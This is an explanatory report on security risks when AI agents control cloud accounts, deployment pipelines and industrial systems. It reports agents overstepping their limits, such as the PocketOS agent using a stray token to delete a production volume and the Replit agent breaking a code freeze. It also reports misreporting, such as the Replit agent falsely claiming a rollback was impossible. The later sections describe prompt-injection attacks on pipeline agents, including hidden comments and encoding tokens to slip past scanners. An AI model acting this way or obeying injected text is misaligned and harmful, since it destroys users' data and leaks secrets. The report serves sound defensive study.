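# Security risks when AI agents control cloud, deployment pipelines and industrial systems

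## What the agents are and what they are connected to

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools, reads the results and continues. A chatbot can explain how to delete a server, but an agent with the right tool can delete it. Organisations now use agents to change the computing resources they rent from cloud providers and to review and repair software inside the automated pipelines that release it. More tentatively, they are connecting agents to the systems that run physical plants such as waterworks and factories. A poorly written rule about what an agent may do in any of these systems can lead to an outage, a stolen credential, a compromised release or a dangerous physical command.

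An agentic AI system combines a language model with external tools, outside data sources, a memory and a planning procedure, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with five partner agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Some agents also start other agents and give them parts of the job.

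### The agent loop, and where permissions enter it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the loop that drives its coding agent, Claude Code, and most other agents work in much the same way. The model receives a goal, standing instructions and a description of each tool it can call. It replies with text, a tool request or both. Ordinary software around the model executes the request and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request.

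In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests in one file of a program. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file and reruns the tests. They all pass, and it reports that it has finished. The user supplied only the goal, and the model chose the steps. A vaguer goal, such as "improve this codebase", leaves the model more steps to choose. Unless someone caps the number of turns or the spending, the agent continues until the model stops calling tools.

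One of the two places where permissions enter this loop is the agent's own software, between the model's request and its execution. A developer who sets up Claude Code can list tools that run without asking and tools that never run, and can narrow a rule to particular commands. The permission mode governs the remaining calls, for instance by requiring a person to approve each one. The loop continues after a refusal. The model receives the rejection as a tool result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Trying a different approach is useful when a command contained a typing error, but much less desirable when someone blocked the command deliberately.

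Human approval also offers less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, but the company also describes users who stop paying close attention after approving many prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced most of these prompts on its individual and team plans with a classifier, a model that checks proposed actions and blocks those it classifies as destructive or out of bounds (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

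The other place is the service that receives the command. A cloud provider or code-hosting site checks the credential that comes with a request, usually a token, which is a secret string that gives its holder a set of permissions on that service. The service does not receive the conversation that led to the request, so if the token permits deletion, the deletion goes ahead even if the agent's written instructions forbid it. An agent that can read the files on a machine can often read tokens that people left there for other purposes. It can then do anything permitted by any of the credentials it can read, which may be far more than the author of its instructions had in mind. Security engineers try to limit this through least privilege, which means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires, for only as long as it needs them.

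### Cloud accounts

Companies rent servers, databases, storage and networks from cloud providers such as Amazon or Google. A company's engineers create, change and delete these resources through an interface called the control plane, which they reach from a web page, typed commands or other programs. Anyone with sufficient rights in the control plane can delete the servers that run the company's website. The company's customers use only the website and never the control plane.

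Many teams now write infrastructure as code instead of issuing these commands one by one. They describe the cloud resources they want in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates or removes resources to match. Terraform compares the files with its record of what already exists, prints a plan of the differences and, once someone approves the plan, sends the requests needed to make the changes to the control plane. This suits language models well, because a company's whole computing estate becomes text to edit. An omission also acts as an instruction, so if a database is in Terraform's record but no longer in the files, Terraform's plan will include deleting it.

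Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to remove the test servers left over from a trial. The agent finds the file that describes them, deletes it and applies the change. If the file also described the database of live orders, this deletes the database too, probably within minutes. Restoring the file creates a new, empty database, and the shop can recover the orders only if a backup survived elsewhere. Real companies have had outages of this general kind.

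### Software pipelines

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline is a series of automated steps that test, build and release software after someone proposes or accepts a change. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, a proposed change is called a pull request. When a programmer opens one, GitHub usually starts a runner, a temporary machine that fetches the proposed code and follows the steps in a workflow file stored alongside the project's code.

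The runner needs secrets to do much of this. A repository token lets it post comments or alter the project. Later steps may need a key to publish the finished package, or a cloud credential to install the new version on live servers. The cloud credential also gives the pipeline access to the control plane.

A conventional pipeline runs fixed scripts, but an agent placed in one reads the proposed change, decides what to look at and chooses its own commands. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on such agents, searched GitHub in September 2026 for workflow files that refer to ready-made pipeline agents from the three big AI companies. It found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's, 2,200 for OpenAI's and 1,600 for Google's. These counts presumably include files that nobody runs any more, so they indicate the scale of adoption rather than the number of agents in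 use.

For example, a stranger might submit a spelling correction to the manual of a free calendar program that one volunteer maintains. The agent starts automatically, reads the change and the stranger's description of it, and posts a comment that the correction looks fine, which saves the volunteer five minutes. The stranger needed only a free account to put text into the model's input on a machine that held the project's token. The volunteer could require approval before every run. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval blocks an attack because the agent never starts, but the contributor then gets no automatic review. Granting approval exposes the project again.

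### Industrial plants

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. Its basic unit is the control loop, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A sensor measures something, such as the level of water in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the value it is meant to maintain, and sends a signal to an actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor. The cycle repeats at intervals of milliseconds to minutes while the process runs.

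The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. Operators monitor and command many PLCs through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. A SCADA control centre may collect readings from its remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and can send them new setpoints. An agent's loop resembles a control loop in that both take a reading and then act on it. But a PLC runs a fixed program, while the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently on two occasions when the prompts look identical.

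Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, which is separate equipment that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, for example by closing a fuel valve when pressure gets too high. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, so it should keep working if the ordinary controls fail. Engineers traditionally kept it physically apart from everything else, but NIST notes that some modern designs let it communicate with the control system.

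Engineers commonly sort this equipment using the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to the office. The version below comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from government agencies in several countries.

| Purdue level | What is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices |
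| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens for one process or line |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the store of past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks |

Levels 0 to 3 typically have predictive models, which learn from sensor data to spot problems such as a failing pump. CISA finds that language models typically sit at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the plant exports. The usual agent in an industrial company is therefore still levels above equipment such as valves, and the risk it poses depends heavily on which connections lead down to that equipment.

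An agent in a water utility's office might read the past month's tank levels and tomorrow's electricity prices, and conclude that the pumps should fill the town's water tower at night. If data only flows up from the plant, the agent can only suggest this to staff. If it can also write to the SCADA system that controls the pumps, it can start them by changing the setpoint.

Mistakes are also harder to repair in industrial systems than in office IT. Staff often cannot restart a malfunctioning component without disrupting the process, and they plan outages days or weeks ahead. The equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and NIST notes that many systems lack features such as encryption, error logging or password protection.

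### The three settings compared

The entries below describe typical arrangements, but outsiders' access varies between systems. Fewer outsiders have access to a private software project than to a public one, and an industrial plant with insecure network connections can be as easy for them to reach as any website.

| | Cloud control plane | CI/CD pipeline | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|---|
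| Who can write what the agent reads? | Mostly staff; outsiders through web pages, support requests or logs | On a public project with automatic review, anyone with an account | Mostly staff and equipment suppliers; outsiders through connected office systems |
| How fast does an action take effect? | Seconds to minutes | Minutes on the runner; a bad release spreads as users update | Milliseconds to minutes at the controller; the physical process may respond more slowly |
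| Can people undo it? | Settings, yes; deleted data only from a surviving backup | Code, yes; a leaked secret stays leaked until someone replaces it | A setpoint, yes; a spill or an injury, no |
| What is the worst outcome? | Long outage and permanent loss of data | Malicious code on the machines of everyone who installs the software | Death, injury or environmental damage |

### How an agent comes to do harm

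Sometimes an agent mistakes a shared database for a test copy, or someone else's work for its own, and acts on that belief. Anthropic classifies these cases as honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges how much an action will affect.

An outsider can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as instructions. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is meant to process as text in the same context, and no mechanism reliably makes it follow only the operator's instructions. For example, a pull request might contain a sentence telling the reviewing agent to run a command and paste the output into a public comment. A variant, config-file injection, hides the instruction in a project file that the agent's software loads as trusted guidance. The programmer Simon Willison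 wrote in August 2026 that he worried more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

An agent can also understand its task but exceed its authority in pursuing it. For example, it may lack permission for a step, find another token on the machine and use that. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical case of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they force restarts. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and distinguishes it from that of a misaligned model, which follows a goal of its own. In March 2026 the company wrote that it was not then seeing misaligned models in practice. The two can look the same to whoever runs the affected system, because in both cases the agent takes a step that nobody authorised and no outsider prompted.

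The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. If someone tells an agent to "clean up old branches" and it deletes branches that colleagues still needed, some readers will call it a misunderstanding, while others will say the agent should have asked first.

How far the harm spreads depends heavily on the rules that govern the agent. The same misreading produces a wrong report if the agent holds a read-only token, and an outage if it holds an administrator's token. A governance failure is a rule about an agent's permissions, approval or ownership that is missing, wrong or not enforced. For example, a rule that lets a calendar assistant open every employee's meetings is wrong. If an agent's software checks its permissions only at start-up and relies on the result all week, the rule is not enforced after that first check.

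In another of the Directorate's invented scenarios, an agent installs security patches and can write anywhere in a company's file systems. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The employee has no right to delete the logs, but the agent has permission, and no rule limits who can ask it to use that permission. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy. It is hard to spot afterwards because the records show a trusted identity taking a permitted action.

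## Destructive changes made with valid credentials

An agent can destroy a production system, the live one customers use, without an attacker being involved. It only has to make one mistake during a task while holding a credential that permits deletion. Agents reportedly deleted live resources this way in four widely publicised cases between July 2025 and April 2026, though Amazon disputes the usual description of its case.

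### What an agent can reach

For a credential c, let P(c) be the set of actions that a service will carry out for whoever presents c. If an agent can read the credentials c1, c2 and so on, its reachable actions are

R = P(c1) ∪ P(c2) ∪ ...

The symbol ∪ means union, so an action belongs to R if at least one credential permits it. The formula has no term for the agent's task, its written instructions or each credential's intended purpose, because the service checks only the credential.

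Suppose a theatre ticket company tests changes on a staging system, a copy of its live system. The staging server will not start, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent's machine holds two credentials.

| Credential | Why it is there | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| c1, staging token | The engineer issued it for this task | Read the staging logs; restart the staging server; delete the staging database |
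| c2, token in an old script | A colleague used it last year to change the website's address | Change the website's address; restart the live server; delete the live database |

The task needs two actions, reading the logs and restarting the staging server, but R contains six. If the first token produces an error and the agent tries the second, it is now working on production. If it then guesses wrong about which database is broken, it can delete the record of every ticket sold.

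If an engineer narrowed the staging token so that it no longer permitted deletion, R would still contain five actions, including deleting the live database. Removing the old token instead would leave three actions, all on the staging system. Restricting the agent's own token therefore achieves little while a broader one is stored in another file on the same machine.

R is an upper limit on the damage. It doesn't measure how likely damage is, since an agent may have access to a powerful token for years without using it. R can also grow during a task, because some credentials let their holder create new ones.

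Agents can often read more credentials than people expect. TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a case that the security company NordLayer found with its own monitoring product. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed it to a settings file for one access token. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the personnel and business-reporting systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant printed all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs on a machine share), which exposed more passwords. NordLayer reported no deletions, but the assistant had collected far more access than a code review needs.

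### PocketOS and a forgotten token

PocketOS, a start-up that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without asking anyone, it searched the project's files and found a token for Railway, the company's cloud provider, in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete a storage volume, the virtual disk that held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

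Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token for routine work on web domains. He says Railway gave no warning that the same token could delete production volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it. This token had the widest scope available, covering everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation page did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

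Railway's website gave people 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately and irreversibly. Engineers had relied on immediate deletion in their own scripts for years. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the programming interface as well.

The backups seemed to disappear with the database. Crane blamed Railway for storing volume backups in the same volume as the original data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway also kept disaster-recovery copies at another site, whether or not a customer had set up backups.

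Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS got back. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data-security company Cyera, reports that recovery took more than two days, relied partly on a three-month-old backup and left some recent data permanently lost. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Railway has an obvious interest in reporting a full recovery. But Crane, who had just criticised Railway in public, announced in a 27 April post reproduced by Tom's Hardware that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered.

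The Cyera account cites *The Guardian* and matches the situation in the days before that message. At that point, rental firms were missing recent reservations, and PocketOS staff were rebuilding them from payment receipts and email logs, according to the news digest Particle.news. PocketOS most likely recovered its database eventually, in full or nearly so, although this rests on what the two companies have said. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours, which may be the time until some service resumed rather than until the data came back.

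### Kiro and the dispute over its cause

At Amazon, the engineer's own permissions were already too broad, so the agent did not need to find a stray token. Early in 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had suffered a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. They said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

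Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service, Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon said storage, databases and computing were unaffected and no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* places the region in mainland China.

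The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro made the change or dispute the 13 hours, although it calls the interruption brief. Elsewhere, the company called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", Gizmodo reported. Amazon's figures show that the trouble affected a single billing tool in one region, so "AWS outage" was a misleading description.

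The companies' and newspaper's accounts also agree that the missing barrier was a tighter limit on permissions. The *Financial Times* article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, quotes Amazon saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon calls this an access-control issue rather than one of AI autonomy, a distinction that matters for its reputation because it sells Kiro. But the accident can be both, since the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent selected it from the actions they allowed.

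An Amazon spokesperson said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before any action and that users configure what it may do, PYMNTS reported in *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. So either an engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the default. Amazon's statement does not specify which, and the two would call for different remedies. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access.

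The *Financial Times* also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer, citing three employees. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and no public evidence settles the dispute. In a separate dispute over failures on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools. It attributed that incident to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, and said the newspaper had corrected some of its original claims. The evidence that an agent deleted live resources is therefore reasonable for the December interruption but much weaker for the alleged earlier outage.

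### DataTalks.Club and the wrong state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses, and teaches Terraform. On 26 February 2026, he lost the whole course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, his account of the loss, is the most detailed of the four. Its main technical lesson concerns a file most people never look at.

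Terraform checks its configuration files against a state file, which records the real resource that each item in the configuration refers to. For example, it links "course database" to one particular database in one AWS account. The `apply` command makes the changes needed to match the configuration, while `destroy` deletes what the state file lists. Both commands therefore have very different effects depending on which state file is on the machine.

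| State file on the machine | What `apply` does | What `destroy` does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Tries to create a second copy of everything | Finds nothing to delete |
| Lists only accidental copies | Creates the copies still missing | Deletes the copies |
| Old file that lists the live system | Changes the live system to match the configuration | Deletes the live system |

Grigorev passed through all three rows in about an hour. He wanted to move another website to AWS and decided to add it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. His agent, Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

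Grigorev had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. When the agent ran Terraform, it found no record of existing resources and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those. It began removing them one at a time through AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the old state file, and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. When the agent unpacked the archive, the old state file replaced the new one, and Grigorev did not notice.

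The agent then said that it could not finish the job piece by piece and would run `terraform destroy`, which it considered cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev found this logical and let it go ahead. The command would have removed the duplicates if Terraform had been using the new state file, but it was using the old one, so the command removed the live platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

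Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing state file could not have caused the deletion by itself, because without it Terraform had no record of the platform. The deletion happened only after the correct production state file was restored where the agent was about to run `destroy`. Restoring a missing state file is normally the right repair, but here it meant that `destroy` would delete the production platform.

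AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database, as the request specified. Grigorev upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows. Like PocketOS, he recovered his data because the provider held a copy he could not access. Customers should not count on a provider having such a copy.

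Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run commands that he should have checked. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. His own experience supports this. `destroy` was a reasonable command for removing duplicates, so someone judging it by name could easily have approved it, as he did. If the new website had been in a separate AWS account, the same mistake would have destroyed only that unfinished site.

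### Replit and the agent's account of itself

Replit's AI agent builds and runs software that users describe. In July 2025, the agent deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur building an application on Replit. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the missing barrier in a post that LatestLY reproduces, writing that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". He also promised changes to make freezes work, so the freeze had apparently been only an instruction, with no software to enforce it. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and Fortune (2025) reports that it also introduced a mode in which the agent can only plan.

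The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. But Lemkin reported that the rollback worked, and Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, says that rollbacks restore database changes. A user who believed the agent might have given up on data that could still be recovered.

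The agent also explained its conduct, writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and scoring the catastrophe at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. A language model asked why it did something generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, much as it generates any other text. People who delete a database often panic, and often say so afterwards, so a model trained on human writing can readily write the same thing. The agent's explanation is therefore not evidence that anything resembling panic caused the deletion, although many reports treated it as a confession.

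Investigators can use the agent's factual statements as leads and check them against the service's logs. The agent was right that it had deleted the database but wrong about the rollback, and it sounded equally confident both times. No log can confirm the reasons it gave for its actions, so the dependable explanation of the Replit incident is Masad's, that a development agent could write to a production database.

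### Further cases in July and October 2026

A similar incident involved a stronger model a year later. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) recounts a developer's Reddit post about Claude Opus 5, which he had connected directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. One Prisma command uses a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes and then rebuilds from a list of past changes. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables. Two of them vanished completely because the list of changes was outdated and did not include them.

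The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer what it had done. He restored part of the content from backups and other sources. As in Grigorev's case, the tool worked as designed but acted on the wrong target.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, OpenAI warned that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, although the absolute rates were low. Several developers soon reported that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files or databases. At least one had given it full access to his computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

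OpenAI had a similar case internally. A user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (servers simulated in software). The agent could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and deleted workspaces that may have contained unsaved work. The PocketOS agent had also met an obstacle and substituted a different credential that nobody had approved.

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. The evidence here is weaker because the claim about the agent comes from unnamed sources, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" after an investigation. TV4 confirms that files disappeared and the backup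 system failed. The raw footage survived, but the broadcaster moved the premiere from November to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

### What the Cyera count measures

The largest published count of such cases comes from Halamish and Tokarev at Cyera. They collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, the security press, research and discussion threads. They cleaned and sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system caused harm with no outside attacker.

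Deletion is the most common specific type of damage they list, with 65 incidents. They attribute the great majority of these to coding agents that could act without a confirmation step. Another 30 incidents disrupted services or physical operations, 23 silently corrupted information, and 19 cost money, for instance when agents stuck in endless loops ran up bills.

The study's three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, but it does not explain how their total of 218 relates to the 188 or the 344. The dataset also mixes settings. It counts frozen robotaxis as service disruption, and one deletion example involves a user's home folder and programs on a Windows computer. The study repeats the report of two AWS outages without mentioning Amazon's denial, so its verification evidently did not exclude disputed claims.

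Cyera also sells software to protect company data, including a product for supervising agents, so it benefits if customers see a growing danger. Many of the cases have a public record that anyone can read, but Cyera's commercial interest is a reason for caution about the study's claim that the true number is much larger. That claim rests on conversations with customers and on the plausible argument that companies keep embarrassing accidents quiet.

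The most serious limitation of the count is that it doesn't include the total number of tasks in which an agent could have deleted something. It therefore shows that these accidents recur across many products and users, but not how likely one is in any given task. If people gave agents a million such tasks over those 33 months, 65 deletions would mean about one in 15,000 tasks, while a billion tasks would make it one in 15 million. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents in companies. More use would produce more accidents even if each agent became safer, and press interest after the first famous cases probably encouraged people to report later ones.

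It is still useful to count cases without an attacker separately, because security work has concentrated on attackers. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* objects that all seven failure modes Microsoft added to its agent taxonomy in 2026 assume an attacker. It identifies a partial exception in the 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. That list includes agents that drift from their purpose without an attacker, and it cites the Replit deletion.

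### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon's argument that manual action could have caused the same interruption applies to all four cases. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the error, but an AI agent did. That fairly describes what happened in December 2025, but it doesn't show whether the accident would have been less likely with a person in the agent's place.

Much of the argument is sound. A person and an agent with the same credentials can take the same actions, so the worst possible outcome is the same. Railway's system treated the deletion request just as it would have treated one from an engineer's script. Conventional software can also do far more damage than Kiro reportedly did. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted services including Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly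 caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The cases do not show that people are consistently more careful, either. Grigorev combined two projects against his agent's advice, and he thought the agent's plan to run `destroy` was sensible when he read it. Abdelwahab argues that a human who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to continue and may make things worse. His employer hosts a great deal of work by agents, but he gives no figures. Claude Opus 5 also did stop and report its error in July.

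Still, an agent and a person with the same permissions can pose different risks, because they may use them differently. A contractor who hit a credential error during a staging task would probably ask for a new password. Few would search unrelated files for another token and use it to delete a disk. An agent can find the token and delete the disk within seconds, before anyone watching understands what it is doing.

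Warnings may also work less well on agents than on people. Many command-line tools stop before a destructive step and print the option that overrides the check. Prisma, the company behind the database tool, says that an agent trying to finish a task will often add that option. It blames this behaviour for a case in which a request to add one field led to the loss of 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to the production database. Hurried engineers override warnings too, but some will pause when they read "all data will be lost".

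OpenAI's system card provides more direct evidence that permissions are only part of the cause. In tests of coding tasks, GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. A model could likewise overstep more or less often than a person.

A fair comparison of people and agents would need the number of destructive errors each makes per thousand production changes when doing similar work. Neither Amazon nor Railway gives this figure in its account. Volume also matters. If an engineer makes ten production changes a week and an agent makes a thousand, the agent must be a hundred times less likely to err on each change to cause the same number of accidents.

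## Untrusted text read by agents in deployment pipelines

No attacker was involved when agents deleted those databases. An agent in a software pipeline is more exposed to attack because it often has to read text written by strangers. On a public project, that text includes pull requests and issues (bug reports or requests that people post on the project's page).

### How a stranger's text reaches the project's secrets

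A stranger who wants to change the calendar program that one volunteer maintains makes a fork, a copy of the project in the stranger's own account, edits a few lines and opens a pull request. A checkout step on the runner downloads the project with the proposed change merged in. Another step builds the agent's prompt, often by pasting the stranger's title and description beside the volunteer's instructions.

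An instruction hidden in the pull request's title, description or files may lead the agent to publish a secret from the runner, such as in its review comment. It may also lead the agent to approve code it should have rejected, which doesn't require a stolen secret. A bad approval matters most if the pipeline merges approved changes automatically or the volunteer has stopped checking the agent's reviews.

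GitHub gives every run a repository token, and by default the checkout step saves it on the runner's disk so later steps can use it. The agent also needs a key for its language model, and maintainers usually store that key as a GitHub secret. The repository token expires when the job ends, but a stolen model key lets the thief run up charges until someone replaces it.

A stranger's access to these secrets depends on the trigger, the line in the workflow file that sets which event starts the workflow. Under `pull_request`, GitHub runs the stranger's version of the project but withholds stored secrets from forks and, by default, makes the repository token read-only. Under `pull_request_target`, GitHub runs the workflow in the original project's context, with its secrets available. Maintainers use this trigger for jobs that need write access, such as labelling strangers' pull requests. Before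 agents arrived, the standard advice was to use `pull_request` for any workflow that runs a stranger's code.

This advice assumes that the danger is running a stranger's code. A fixed script that adds a label can safely hold secrets, because nothing a stranger writes changes what the script does. An agent in the same position may never run the stranger's code, but it reads what the stranger wrote, and that text can change which commands the agent runs with its own permissions.

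Isbarov and colleagues argue that an agent weakens the protection `pull_request` provides, because an outsider can still manipulate its review or make it reveal the repository token. Under `pull_request`, GitHub also withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks, including the model key the agent needs to run. Maintainers who want automatic reviews of outsiders' work therefore have a strong reason to choose `pull_request_target`, which provides the secrets. Workflows that start when someone opens an issue also receive them, because no fork is involved.

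### Attacks on agents from Google, Anthropic and GitHub

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) documented an attack on a workflow in which Google used an agent to sort issues filed about Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent. The workflow inserted each issue's title and text into the prompt through environment variables. This common precaution stops a runner from executing a stranger's text as a command, but it doesn't stop a model from reading the text as an instruction.

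The agent could run only four commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on an issue. It also had access to a Gemini key, a Google Cloud token and the repository token. Daelman's test issue contained a complaint about a broken login button, followed by text made to look like additional official guidance. The agent followed the instructions in that text and edited the issue to show two of the credentials. Anyone can read the issues on a public project, so an agent that can edit them can publish anything it can read.

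Daelman tested this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. His employer, Aikido Security, claims that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same weakness. The claim is hard to assess because Aikido doesn't name the companies and sells tools that scan for such problems.

By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's pipeline agents run only when someone with write permission triggers them, but a maintainer can open them to everyone. Daelman found that an attacker could almost always make a Claude agent opened this way leak a privileged token. This worked even if the workflow pasted no outside text into the prompt, because Claude fetched the text with its own tools. OpenAI's agent became vulnerable only if the maintainer also weakened a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

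In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents in *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026). He developed two of the attacks with colleagues from Johns Hopkins University. The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic agent that checks pull requests for security flaws and pasted each pull request's title straight into its prompt. A malicious title made the agent list the programs running on the machine and their environment variables, then post the model key and repository token as a supposed security finding. The same output appeared in the run's log, which few people read. Google's pipeline agent posted its Gemini key in public after a malicious issue and increasingly insistent comments.

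GitHub's Copilot agent was better defended than the other two, but Guan's attack still exposed four credentials. GitHub had removed sensitive variables from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but the parent program still held them, and a list of running programs revealed them. GitHub also scanned the agent's work for strings that looked like tokens before uploading it, but the scanner didn't recognise them once the agent had encoded them. A firewall blocked connections to unapproved addresses, but it had to allow GitHub itself, so the agent could upload the stolen data in a pull request.

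A person had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot before this attack could begin. That offered little protection, because Guan had put the instructions in a comment that GitHub's website does not display but the model receives.

Microsoft (2026) found a similar gap in Anthropic's general pipeline agent, Claude Code Action. Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with the secrets removed. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's main process, and could open a system file that lists that process's environment variables, including the Anthropic key. Microsoft's injected text presented the request as a compliance review and told the model to leave out the key's recognisable opening characters. This got past both the model's tendency to refuse to print credentials and GitHub's scanner.

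Finding the gap took some skill. Microsoft's researchers first let a frontier model examine the agent from outside for an hour, which produced nothing useful. They succeeded only after giving the model the agent's code and directing its work. But once someone has found such a gap, an attacker may only need to post an issue on a project with the vulnerable settings to exploit it.

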